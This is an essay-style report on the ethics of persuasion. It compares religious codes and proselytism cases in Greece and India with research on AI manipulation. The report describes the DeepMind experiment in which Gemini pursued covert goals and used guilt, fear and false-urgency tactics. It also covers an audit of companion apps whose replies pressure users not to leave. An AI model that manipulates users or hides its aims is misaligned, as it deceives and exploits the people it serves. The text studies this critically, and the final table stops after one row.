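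Dowhower accepts all fifteen criteria but still thinks the book fails people whom religious groups have harmed. He had belonged for more than thirty years to the International Cultic Studies Association, which studies abusive groups, and he objects that Thiessen dismisses much of the research on cults as imprecise. He wonders whether Thiessen has ever met a victim and their family. The objection is especially strong against this theory because it relies on case-by-case judgment. Anyone judging that way needs detailed knowledge of cases, including from people who later felt deceived, and should not dismiss their testimony for being imprecise.

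### The claim that conversion is violence

Thiessen's continuum doesn't help someone who thinks all attempts to convert people are bad. The Hindu monk Swami Dayananda Saraswati took that position in *Conversion Is an Act of Violence* (1999). He divided religions into aggressive ones, such as Christianity, which seek converts, and non-aggressive ones, such as Hinduism, Judaism and Shinto, which do not. He argued that because only the aggressive religions attack, a rule that treats both kinds equally does not protect the non-aggressive ones.

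In *Countering Conversion*, a 2003 interview, Saraswati argued that conversion mainly harms the people around the convert. He believed that a person's connection to what lies beyond the world is the innermost part of that person, so a conversion deeply hurts the family and the whole community that hears of it. He ranked spiritual hurt as worse than physical or emotional hurt. He added that a missionary has to criticise a person's religion and culture to convert them, and that the convert then has to disown parents and ancestors.

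The other harm is to culture. Saraswati noted that Hindu families in Tamil Nadu draw patterns in rice flour at the entrance to their homes, and that converts stop doing so. Nobody would let the Egyptian government flatten a pyramid to build housing, he wrote, and living traditions deserve at least as much protection. He overstated some of his examples, such as his claim that Christian converts give up saris, which many Indian Christian women wear. But it is hard to deny his general point that religion and culture often can't be separated.

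Bauman (2015) argues in *The Violence of Conversion* that whether the claim makes sense depends on how one defines both "religion" and "violence". If a religion is a set of beliefs that each person may examine, criticising it is ordinary argument, but if it is an inheritance that holds a family together, even polite criticism does damage. Bauman also warns that the claim can easily become a justification for attacks on missionaries. Saraswati's essay shows how this can happen, since he wrote that acute religious hurt "explodes into violence", which leaves out the attackers' choice to act.

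The objection fails as a rule about persuasion because it leaves out the convert. If hurting relatives were enough to make a conversion wrong, relatives could veto what an adult believes. Thiessen partly addresses the concern with his criteria on identity and cultural sensitivity, under which missionaries should respect communal ties. But these criteria govern how one missionary behaves, and Saraswati, like Wande Abimbola, was worried about the combined effect of many conversions. Similarly, millions of AI conversations could each be unobjectionable but together leave people thinking more alike, and inspecting a single conversation for pressure would not reveal that harm.

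### What philosophers and AI researchers mean by manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), a paper led from Google DeepMind, treats persuasion as a broad category that includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Under its definitions, a chatbot's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to have such an effect by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, so that it is likely to degrade the user's decision-making.

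They built on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's 2019 definition of manipulation as influence that is intentional and covert and that exploits "decision-making vulnerabilities". Susser was also one of the 2024 authors. From the philosopher Robert Noggle they took the view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. It is wrong because it fails to respect a person's autonomy.

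Noggle's view is a secular version of the Catholic bishops' 1965 argument that improper persuasion wrongs the listener whatever it achieves, and it doesn't depend on the idea that faith must be free. It also gives a sensible answer about the man whom a chatbot frightens into seeing a doctor about a real tumour. The chatbot wronged him if it exploited his fear to bypass his judgment, but saving his life may well outweigh that wrong.

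These researchers agree with much in the religious codes. Both accept honest argument and reject deception. El-Sayed and colleagues list manipulative strategies including social conformity pressure, fearmongering, threats, scapegoating and promises without substance, most of which an experienced missionary would recognise. They also list cherry-picking, which is what a preacher does when he compares his own religion's ideals with another religion's failings.

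One important difference between the tests is how much has to go wrong before persuasion counts as manipulation. Persuasion fails Thiessen's rationality test only if it sidesteps reason entirely, so a preacher who gives evidence for the resurrection and then spends half an hour on the torments of hell passes. He might fail the DeepMind test, because under that test it is enough to degrade his listeners' decision-making. Yet El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that relevant emotions belong in good reasoning, and if hell exists, fear of it is very relevant. It is therefore hard to classify the sermon without first deciding whether the preacher is right about hell, which is the kind of judgment that people who write such rules hope to avoid.

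They also classify inducement differently. Thiessen treats it as one of four forms of coercion, and all the main codes condemn it. El-Sayed and colleagues define coercion partly in terms of "irresistible incentives", and exploitation as taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. They set aside exploitation and physical coercion because they regard AI's capacity for both as largely hypothetical. So inducement, the form of influence that most worried missionaries' critics, has little place in their account.

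The last big difference is over motive and concealment. Thiessen requires love as the main motive, and Wakefield regards a friendship with the hidden purpose of sharing faith as manipulation, even if every word is true. El-Sayed and colleagues require neither intention nor covertness in their definition of manipulative outputs. They note that the philosopher Michael Klenk doubts that manipulation has to be covert. He seems right, since a mother who makes her son feel guilty about leaving the church may be manipulating him openly. Leaving out intention is useful for AI, because an investigator can examine what a chatbot wrote without first deciding whether it intended anything.

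Even so, El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames a client about their body. Thiessen's problem of the middle cases thus also arises outside evangelism.

### DeepMind's experiment

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much manipulation adds to an AI model's influence. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people recruited through crowd-work platforms (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India).

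Each participant first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with arguments weighted towards one side. The rest discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In every conversation, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In about half, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

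The team then measured whether participants' views had changed and whether they would act on the change. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars or pounds to a fictitious campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects, and could trade their bonus for a trial. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

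To measure manipulation, the researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model counted the cues, after the team had checked such judgments against 5,401 annotations by crowd-workers, experts and the researchers themselves. The team used this method only on the policy conversations, because they had validated it only there. Automated counting may be the closest thing to Thiessen's case-by-case judgment that could work across millions of conversations.

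When told to manipulate, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses. With only a goal, it did so in 8.8%. So the researchers could not remove manipulation just by leaving it out of the instructions. The effects on participants were less tidy:

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held their original view more strongly | Both AI versions beat the cards; no significant difference between them | The version told to manipulate did best, then the version with only a goal, then the cards | The version with only a goal did worse than the cards |
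| Changed sides | Both AI versions beat the cards; no significant difference between them | Both AI versions beat the cards; no significant difference between them | The version told to manipulate beat both the others |
| Agreed in principle to act | Both AI versions beat the cards; no significant difference between them | No significant differences | No significant differences |
| Committed money | No significant differences | Both AI versions beat the cards; no significant difference between them | No significant differences |

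On public policy, the model used manipulative cues in more than three times as many responses when instructed to manipulate, but without a significant gain in influence. That doesn't prove the gain was zero. In each of the other two subjects, the instruction made a difference on one measure, but nobody counted cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear whether the cues were responsible.

Some cues may backfire. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing when their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned other groups or raised doubts about their surroundings. These are only correlations, so the model might, for instance, have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons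 they made.

Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to action, although the conversations strengthened their beliefs less. A developer who tests a chatbot only on Americans could therefore miss how it affects people in other countries.

For the ethics of persuasion, the experiment's main limit is that the model never openly told people which side it was on. The researchers define rational persuasion as having transparent goals, so even the milder version of Gemini fell short of it. That version would also have broken the Christian Muslim Forum's guideline on being honest about motives. Because the experiment compared heavier and lighter manipulation, both with a hidden aim, it doesn't show how either would compare with an AI model that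 argued just as hard but announced its purpose at the start. Separate studies of hidden incentives come closer to testing that comparison.

### Judging the means or the results

On public policy, a regulator would treat the two versions of Gemini very differently if it judged them by their means, but would have little reason to if it judged them by their results. The DeepMind researchers draw this distinction between *process harm*, the wrong done to a person's reasoning, and *outcome harm*, the damage that follows if the persuasion works. Manipulation always involves process harm, but outcome harm can also follow from honest persuasion, as when sound advice about diet leads someone into an eating disorder.

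Religious codes deal almost entirely with the means of persuasion. Even Thiessen's criterion on "results" restrains the missionary's interest in success and doesn't cover whether converts end up better off. The drafters of the codes had little choice, since they disagreed about which conversions were good. El-Sayed and colleagues favour attention to process for a similar reason: people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a given outcome is wrong. They point out that advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

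Rules about results also have practical weaknesses. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues observe that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. A test of significant harm could miss these small harms. Before release, a developer can inspect what a model writes but can only guess how it will affect readers.

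The experiment suggests that developers could give up manipulation without much harm to honest persuasion, at least on political subjects. But it also suggests that a ban on manipulative techniques might do little to curb an AI system's influence, because the version of Gemini with only a goal used far fewer of them and still moved people more than the cards did. An operator who secretly wanted to shift opinion on a policy could obey such a ban almost completely and lose little of the effect. To restrain that operator, a rule would have to require the chatbot to tell people what it is trying to get them to believe.

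## What happened when courts and governments drew the line?

Elmer Thiessen did not want his criteria for ethical evangelism to become law, partly because they are vague. Greece had already spent decades enforcing a law at least as vague. The dictatorship of Ioannis Metaxas made proselytism a crime in 1938. A year later it defined the offence as trying, directly or indirectly, to "intrude on" the beliefs of someone of another faith in order to undermine them. Its list of forbidden means, much of which could have come from a church's own code of conduct, covered inducement, moral support, material assistance, fraud, and taking advantage of a person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

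### A doorstep in Crete

The law's best-known defendant was Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman who had become a Jehovah's Witness in 1936. Police had arrested him more than sixty times for proselytism, according to the European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). On 2 March 1986, he and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki, whose husband was the cantor at a local Orthodox church. They told her they brought good news, talked about pacifism and the Swedish politician Olof Palme, and read to her from a religious book. The visit lasted ten or fifteen minutes. The cantor called the police, and the couple spent the night at the station.

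A local court sentenced each of them to four months in prison. On appeal, judges acquitted the wife and reduced her husband's sentence to three months, which they converted into a fine. They reasoned that he had analysed scripture "skilfully" and that Kyriakaki could not challenge him "for want of adequate grounding in doctrine". Kyriakaki had testified that the conversation did not influence her beliefs. One appeal judge dissented because he saw no evidence that a cantor's wife was especially naive or ignorant of Orthodox doctrine.

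The European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion. The judges said this freedom includes in principle "the right to try to convince one's neighbour", because without that right the freedom to change one's religion would probably "remain a dead letter". They then distinguished Christian witness from improper proselytism, relying on a 1956 report by the World Council of Churches. This brought a distinction that churches had written for their own voluntary use into European human rights law. The judges said improper proselytism could mean offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, or even using violence or brainwashing.

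But the judges declined to define improper proselytism, and they left the Greek statute in force. They objected that the Greek courts had repeated the statute's wording without specifying what was improper about Kokkinakis's conduct. By eight votes to one, they held that the offence was clear enough, because published Greek decisions showed how courts applied it.

Those decisions are not very reassuring. Greek courts had convicted people for promising refugees cheap housing or offering a scholarship, which any of the religious codes would condemn if the offer depended on conversion. But they had also convicted people for sending booklets to Orthodox priests, and in 1990 a court convicted Witnesses for stopping a priest in his car and trying to give him booklets. Priests are among the people least likely to be exploited through ignorance of doctrine. Other Greek courts had acquitted people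 who distributed booklets from door to door.

In Strasbourg, the Greek judge, Nicolas Valticos, dissented. He thought the statute protected people from a kind of "rape of the beliefs of others", and described Kokkinakis as a hardened specialist in conversion who had swooped on a naive woman. Judges Foighel and Loizou also dissented, arguing that teaching a religion must be open and that the couple had entered the house on a false pretext. They had a point, since Kyriakaki testified that she would not have let the visitors in if they had told her they were Jehovah's Witnesses. But the Cretan judges had convicted Kokkinakis of exploiting her inexperience, not of hiding who he was.

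Two other judges thought the majority had not gone far enough. Judge Martens argued that a state must be neutral between religions and so has no "touchstone" for deciding which attempts to convert are improper, though it can still prosecute a missionary who assaults someone. Judge Pettiti objected that the statute let officials assess a listener's weakness in order to punish the speaker. He preferred precise offences to cover coercive acts and protect minors, with ordinary law, such as the law on misrepresentation, protecting adults.

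Martens's argument from neutrality seems too strong. A court does not need to judge anyone's theology to see that a landlord has threatened to evict a tenant unless she attends his church. The argument works much better against words like "naïvety", because a judge who finds a belief absurd will easily conclude that anyone who accepts it is naive.

### Rank in the air force

Five years later, the same court had to decide how much the relationship between speaker and listener matters. *Larissis* (1998), reprinted by CESNUR, an Italian centre for the study of new religions, concerned three Pentecostal officers in one unit of the Greek air force. Dimitrios Larissis had discussed religion with one airman about 30 times, and Ioannis Sarandis had done so with the same man about 50 times. The airman said they were very good officers and always polite, but that their approaches bothered him. Another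 airman testified that he felt obliged to take part because the officers outranked him.

Sarandis and the third officer, Savvas Mandalarides, had also tried to convert civilians. Mandalarides preached once to a family and their neighbours after calming a delirious relative. Over about five months, both men urged Anastassia Zounara, whose marriage was breaking down, to join their church. They told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil.

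The European judges accepted the officers' convictions for proselytizing airmen but found that those for proselytizing civilians violated the officers' freedom of religion. Larissis had no convictions involving civilians, so only the other two men won part of their case.

The judges explained that what would be an "innocuous exchange of ideas" between civilians may amount to harassment in the armed forces, where a subordinate finds it difficult to rebuff a superior or leave the conversation. They found no evidence of threats or inducements, but it was enough that two of the airmen had felt pressure because of the officers' rank, "even if this pressure was not consciously applied". A commanding officer's invitation to read the Gospel can therefore be improper, whatever the officer intends, even when the same invitation would be acceptable from a neighbour. A chatbot has no rank, but people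 whose employer or school requires them to use one may find it hard to end a conversation about politics or faith.

The principle is sound, but the judges applied it oddly to two people. One was a third airman, Nikolaos Kafkas, who told the Greek appeal court that he had started the religious discussions himself and that nobody had pressed him to convert. His father had told the trial court the opposite. The European judges deferred to the Greek courts and concluded that Kafkas must have felt constrained, so they used a rule meant to protect his freedom as a reason to disbelieve him. Judge van Dijk dissented on this point because he thought the alleged victim's own testimony should carry more weight than his father's hearsay.

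The judges may have made the opposite mistake with Zounara. They took her eventual break with the church as a sign that the officers had not pressured her improperly. But people can break away even after months of improper pressure. The officers' conduct would have been hard to defend under the Christian Muslim Forum's guidelines, which forbid manipulating personal crises.

Judge Repik also did not see how the officers could have known that approaching soldiers was illegal and approaching civilians was not, since no Greek statute or earlier decision had distinguished between the two. Greece later told the Council of Europe, in a statement reproduced on the legal database Lexploria, that nobody had been prosecuted or convicted in similar cases since the judgment. In Nolan and K. v. Russia (2009), the European Court ruled against Russia for barring an American Unification Church missionary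 from the country without showing that his religious work was a threat.

### India's laws on force, fraud and allurement

India's constitution protects the right to "profess, practise and propagate religion", subject to public order, morality and health. The states of Orissa (now Odisha) and Madhya Pradesh nevertheless passed laws in 1967 and 1968 against converting people by force, fraud or material temptation, which one law called "inducement" and the other "allurement". A Christian clergyman facing prosecution in Madhya Pradesh challenged that state's law, and his case reached the Supreme Court of India as *Rev. Stainislaus vs. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1977).

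The Orissa High Court had struck down its state's law, partly because the definition of inducement was vague and could cover many kinds of proselytising. But the Madhya Pradesh High Court had upheld its state's law, reasoning that the law protected the religious freedom of people who might give in to force, fraud or allurement.

The Supreme Court upheld both laws. Its judges consulted dictionaries and decided that to "propagate" a religion means to spread it "by an exposition of its tenets". They held that nobody has a fundamental right to convert another person, because setting out to convert someone interferes with that person's freedom of conscience. They restored the Orissa law without discussing whether "inducement" was vague.

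European judges later protected attempts to convince others, whereas the Indian judges protected only explaining one's faith and treated an attempt to convert someone as a threat to the listener. Explaining and trying to convert are hard to separate in practice, because a preacher who explains her faith well usually hopes that someone will accept it. A prosecutor can use that hope as evidence against her.

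The Indian judges also relied on public order. They reasoned that someone who stirs up communal passions by alleging a forced conversion is likely to threaten the peace. That may well be true, but under this reasoning the state can restrict a persuader because other people are angry, before anyone has shown that the allegation is accurate.

An Indian court later affirmed that citizens have a right to change their beliefs and may convert of their own free will, in a ruling quoted in Minor Matters' *Indian Case Law on Religious Freedom* (2024). But state governments still rely on the 1977 judgment. Former Supreme Court judge R.F. Nariman has therefore called for the Court to revisit it, according to ThePrint.

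Thirteen of India's 28 states now have anti-conversion laws, according to Religion Watch's *Religious conversion under pressure in India*. Karnataka's 2022 law treats gifts, material benefits, employment and free education as allurement, according to Hirehalli (2026) in *Congress dilemma over Karnataka’s anti-conversion Act*. Certain people other than the convert may file a complaint, and the accused must prove that the conversion was lawful. The usual sentence is three to five years, or up to ten if the convert is a woman, a minor or a member of a disadvantaged caste or tribe. The state's Congress party government decided in June 2023 to repeal the law, but it was still in force in late November 2026.

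The religious codes mostly object to aid with religious conditions. But once a legislature lists free education as a possible allurement, a mission school may come under suspicion even if it asks for nothing in return. The burden of proof makes this worse, because a headteacher would have to show why a former pupil came to believe something.

In March 2026, Maharashtra passed a law with an even longer list. *Maharashtra's anti-conversion law* (Suryawanshi, 2026) lists force, fraud, coercion, misrepresentation, undue influence, allurement, inducement, deception connected with marriage and "other unlawful means". Anyone who wants to convert must notify the authorities 60 days in advance, and officials make the person's name public. Some religious codes also ask for a waiting period, but its purpose is to give the convert time to think, whereas public notice gives hostile relatives and neighbours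 two months to intervene.

Penalties have also risen. Opponents of the Uttar Pradesh law object to its minimum sentence of 20 years for some offences and its strict conditions for bail (SabrangIndia, *Supreme Court seeks states' replies on pleas for stay of anti-conversion laws*, 2025). In Uttarakhand and Rajasthan, sentences can extend to life imprisonment (Vahanvaty and Bharadwaj, *Basic structure touchstone for anti-conversion laws*, 2025).

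### Arrests, convictions and complaints

In both Greece and India, police have arrested many more people than courts have convicted:

| Place and period | Arrests or cases | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1975 to 1992 | 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses arrested; 1,233 sent for trial | 208 |
| Greece, 1991 and 1992 only | 260 Jehovah's Witnesses arrested | 7 |
| Uttar Pradesh, late 2020 to August 2024 | 835 cases; 1,682 people arrested | Fewer than a dozen |
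| Uttarakhand, since 2018 | 62 cases; five full trials | None in those trials |

Kokkinakis supplied the longer set of Greek figures. The Greek government did not dispute them, but they combine proselytism with other charges. The Uttar Pradesh figures come from Vahanvaty and Bharadwaj, who oppose the laws. The Wire reports nearly the same number of cases from official sources and says they implicated at least 2,700 people. Indian trials are slow, so some of these cases may still end in conviction.

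The Uttarakhand record is more informative because it includes completed trials. The Indian Express obtained it through 30 freedom-of-information requests, according to Madhyamam's *Uttarakhand anti-conversion law fails in court*. In all five trials, prosecutors failed to prove force, undue influence, coercion or allurement.

An arrest under a law against unlawful conversion can harm people even if they are later acquitted. *New arrests highlight risk of imprisonment for Indian Christians* (Church Times, February 2026) describes Sushma, a 32-year-old mother who spent weeks in custody after neighbours alleged that her small prayer meeting was an attempt at unlawful conversion. *Christians decry persecution in India's heartland* (Hannan, 2026) reports that police in Uttar Pradesh detained more than a hundred pastors over claims linked to such laws and eventually released them.

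Many of these cases begin with a complaint from someone other than the convert. In October 2025, the Supreme Court threw out several police cases over an alleged mass conversion of 80 to 90 Hindus to Christianity. The complainant was a vice-president of the Vishwa Hindu Parishad, a Hindu nationalist organisation, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Beyond Procedural Relief*. The Wire describes a similar case, in which a member of the same organisation accused a Christian of using healing meetings to convert poor Hindus.

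Muslims were the main target in 34 police reports from nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, according to Article 14's *Muslims Main Target Of UP Anti-Conversion Law, District Courts Refuse Bail*. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles the one in Greece. Kokkinakis argued that nobody could imagine the authorities prosecuting an Orthodox Christian for seeking converts to the dominant church. Even Valticos admitted that the government could not give an example involving another religion, though he thought this natural in a country where nearly everyone was Orthodox. Members of the majority aren't always safe, however. Yadav's *Supreme Court stays proceedings in alleged forced conversion case involving Hindu man* describes a Hindu in Madhya Pradesh whom the authorities accused of forcing a family to convert to Islam.

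The first conviction in Uttar Pradesh, in 2022, involved much more than persuasion. Article 14 reports that the accused, a Muslim factory worker, faced charges of kidnapping and sexually harassing a girl under 18 and forcing her to convert. The court also convicted him under the general criminal code and a child protection law. Maharashtra's first reported case, in August 2026, also involves a man accused of pressuring an underage partner. Both cases fit Pettiti's view that precise laws on coercion and the protection of minors can deal with the worst cases.

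### The argument before India's Supreme Court

Supporters believe the laws protect people who cannot easily protect themselves. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that introduced Karnataka's law, argued that the state needed a dedicated law to prevent forced conversions. This argument has some merit, because a family that depends on a mission for food may be afraid to report it, which is a reason to let other people complain. Supporters can also point out that religious bodies themselves condemn force, fraud and allurement, and that voluntary codes give a victim no way to compel a missionary to stop.

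Critics reply that governments have not shown that the problem is widespread. In Maharashtra, a BJP minister claimed that his department had received more than 100,000 complaints about "love jihad", the alleged practice of Muslims courting Hindus to convert them. A freedom-of-information request reportedly showed that the department's committee had found no complaints of forced conversion. Some people could have been too afraid to complain, but that hardly explains the gap, because the minister claimed that the complaints had already been made.

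The critics also object to the laws' wording. In September 2025, while hearing requests to suspend several of the laws, the Supreme Court separated out a lawyer's petition for a ban on deceitful conversions. Chief Justice B.R. Gavai asked, "Who will find out whether it is a deceitful conversion?" (Onmanorama, 2025). A lawyer for the central government opposed suspending the laws, arguing that the challengers had waited too long.

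The Court has still not ruled on whether the laws are constitutional. The first petitions in the current challenge date from 2020, and Catholic Connect reported that judges had referred the matter to a three-judge bench without holding a substantive hearing. In February 2026, the National Council of Churches in India also challenged the laws of twelve states (Rediff, *National churches body moves SC against anti-conversion law in 12 states*, 2026). In August, D'Souza (*6 years*, 2026) complained that the laws had kept spreading while the Court delayed. On 26 October, Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court issues notice on plea against Chhattisgarh anti-conservation law* (2026) reported that the judges had agreed to take up a challenge to Chhattisgarh's law and would hear it with the cases against Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan.

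### If the ban were aimed at AI

Gavai's question would be just as hard to answer about a chatbot. Suppose a state made it an offence for an AI system to exert undue influence on anyone's beliefs. If a young woman left her parents' church after weeks of talking to a chatbot, her parents might well complain, but they probably wouldn't if the chatbot had used the same methods to persuade her to stay.

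The Greek and Indian experience suggests that prosecutors would first target chatbots that argue for minority beliefs, and small operators such as a minority church with its own AI Bible tutor. A popular chatbot that nudged millions of people towards majority beliefs would attract fewer complaints, despite having far more influence. The pattern might be weaker elsewhere, because both countries have a dominant religion and a long history of conflict over conversion. But political majorities also tend to find their opponents' persuasion more suspicious than their own.

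A vague ban would also restrict AI more than missionaries. The Cretan judges convicted Kokkinakis because he argued skilfully with someone who knew less doctrine than he did. A language model can draw on more theology or tax policy than almost any user knows, so by that standard nearly every persuasive answer could count as exploiting inexperience. The obvious way for developers to stay safe would be to make their chatbots refuse to discuss such subjects.

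This still matters even though a chatbot probably has no freedom of religion to violate. A church that uses one to explain its faith has the freedom that the Strasbourg judges recognised, and users have an interest in getting answers to their questions.

Chatbot conversations can leave an exact record, which helps anyone enforcing such a law. Martens complained that the Greek courts had only an extremely vague idea of what Kokkinakis had said to Kyriakaki. A legislature regulating AI can reasonably demand more precise proof.

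A narrower rule would name acts that an investigator could find in that record. It could forbid a chatbot from threatening to cut off a service unless the user accepts a belief, offering a discount for a declaration of faith, or denying that a political or religious group is paying for the conversation. To meet Repik's objection, it would also list in advance the relationships that call for extra restraint, such as an employer's chatbot talking to staff. The prosecutor would have to identify the messages that broke the rule and prove the case. Complaints would normally come from the user, with exceptions for children and for adults whose dependence on the operator makes complaining risky. The EU's AI Act narrows its ban on manipulative AI with a significant-harm test, but people still have to decide what counts as manipulative.

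Such a rule would miss some real manipulation. A companion chatbot might spend months making a lonely man feel that questioning its political views would betray their friendship, without making a threat or telling a checkable lie. The Greek ban on exploiting "trust" and "need" might cover that, but the same statute led to the conviction of Kokkinakis, a retired man, for a fifteen-minute conversation at someone's home. A law against the chatbot's conduct would need to define that conduct precisely enough to exclude conversations like his.

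## Which listeners need protection?

The religious codes name particular groups, mainly children, poor people, sick people and refugees, whereas the judges in Crete asked whether a listener knew less than the persuader. The codes protect each group for a different reason, and that reason largely determines what a missionary should do.

### Five reasons for extra care

Children need protection because their judgment is immature. The Oslo Coalition's general rule is that missionaries should not direct their work at minors unless both the children and their parents have given informed and explicit consent. If a child wants to convert, the missionary organisation should talk to the parents and try to maintain a good relationship between them and the child. The Coalition set no age of maturity because it varies between cultures and legal systems.

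Destitute adults may have excellent judgment, but their poverty makes it hard to refuse. Sick people, whom the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and its partners cover separately, need protection because of their distress.

Refugees depend on other people's decisions about them. The Oslo Coalition asks missionaries to consider whether asylum seekers might hear a religious invitation as a promise of a residence permit. It also asks them to bear in mind that a convert may face serious difficulties if the authorities send them home. Other listeners, such as the Greek airmen whose officers kept raising religion, cannot easily leave.

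### Rules for doctors and chaplains

A hospital patient is often distressed, dependent on the staff and unable to walk away. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, therefore lets them discuss their own beliefs with a patient only if the patient asks or shows they would welcome it. Doctors must not impose their beliefs or cause distress by expressing them insensitively. In 2012, the Council formally warned Richard Scott, a Christian family doctor in Margate, over how he had spoken about faith to a troubled patient.

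Patients expect chaplains to talk about religion, but under the common code of ethics that North American chaplaincy associations adopted in 2004, chaplains must not impose doctrines or spiritual practices on the people they serve. An atheist should be able to talk to a chaplain about dying without having to hear the case for God.

Waiting for the patient to bring up religion is a good rule because the doctor doesn't have to judge how fragile the patient is. But a patient who wants to keep the doctor's goodwill may show polite interest, and a doctor who is eager to share their faith can easily mistake that for an invitation.

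The rule must also change before it can work for chatbots, because users start nearly all the conversations. A man who asks about funeral costs has not asked what happens after death. Developers would have to apply the rule to each sensitive subject separately, so that starting a conversation doesn't count as an invitation to discuss everything.

### Missionaries in Norway's reception centres

Asylum seekers often face several of these difficulties at once. In *Christian Missionaries and Asylum Seekers*, Stene (2016) examined how Christian activists in Norway approached them and what the activists thought of guidelines for missionary work. Some activists hastened conversions, while others offered practical care that might eventually lead to one. They did not use the language of human rights law, but Stene argues that debates about human rights still influenced them. Their attitudes to the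 guidelines depended on their worldview and how they saw asylum seekers.

That last finding is a warning for anyone who writes such rules, because no guideline will restrain someone who believes that God is above it. One activist insisted on performing exorcisms in his job at a hospital, and a handout from a similar group declared that God "will not be held back by our limitations or by national law".

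The stakes were also higher than in an ordinary religious conversation, because a convert may qualify for protection if converting has made it dangerous to return home. Even a missionary who promises nothing may therefore seem to be offering a way to stay. Officers at Norway's Immigration Appeals Board estimated that about 750 appeals between 2001 and 2014 cited a recent conversion to Christianity, though they stressed that they had no proper statistics. Most of the applicants were Muslims from Iran or Afghanistan.

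Stene studied the missionaries, not the people they approached. *Compass, continuity and change* (2020), based on ethnographic research with women in the centres, describes daily lives with much uncertainty and few meaningful activities. Religion was important to many residents, but the authorities paid little attention to it. In WWRN's *Pentecostalists attract Muslim asylum seekers*, a Norwegian refugee organisation complains that revivalists often put problematic pressure on newcomers. A Muslim guest at one of the revivalists' meetings explained why they had come: "Anything is better than being bored at the center!" Boredom probably brings many people to chatbots too, but none of the main codes lists it as a vulnerability.

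The Church of Norway's bishops' conference (Bispemøtet) responded with detailed guidance in *Dåp av asylsøkere* (2016). The request for baptism must come from the asylum seeker, and preparation should take some time. Before the final decision, the asylum seeker must know that baptism does not automatically bring residence. The priest should also discuss possible reactions from family and the danger of being sent home. Someone who waits to be baptized remains welcome in the congregation, which matters to a person with few other friends in the country. The bishops list the Oslo Coalition's rules among their resources, so at least one large church made use of them.

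The Norwegian state also has rules for asylum centres. The Directorate of Immigration (UDI) updated its *Etiske retningslinjer for frivillige i asylmottak* in 2023. Under these guidelines, volunteers must be careful about displaying their religious or political position, and should avoid forming relationships with residents in their free time, including on social media. Every volunteer signs the guidelines, and a breach can end their work at the centre. UDI's *Generelle krav til drift av asylmottak* (2023) requires centres to shield residents from unwanted attention from outside people and organisations.

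In a template letter for parishes that want to visit a centre, the Church of Norway (Den norske kirke) agrees that residents should not have to face preaching there and says that its visitors will only describe local church activities. This seems a sensible compromise, because residents learn where to find a church and can decide for themselves whether to go.

### Vulnerable people and chatbots

Chatbot conversations have no equivalent of the staff who can check visitors at the door of a reception centre. When Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025, 72% had used an AI companion, and about a third had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a person. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal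 planning or intent.

The evidence on whether chatbots relieve loneliness is mixed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research that found companion chatbots can relieve it. But in a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier at the end. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

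De Freitas and colleagues mainly studied how AI companions respond when a user tries to leave. They tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer.

Five of the apps gave manipulative replies to 37.4% of goodbyes, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none, so a companion app can work without these tactics. Its makers designed it for wellbeing and run it as a public benefit corporation. The audit does not show whether the other companies wrote the tactics in deliberately or trained their models in a way that produced them, but either way the companies earn more when people stay longer.

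To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
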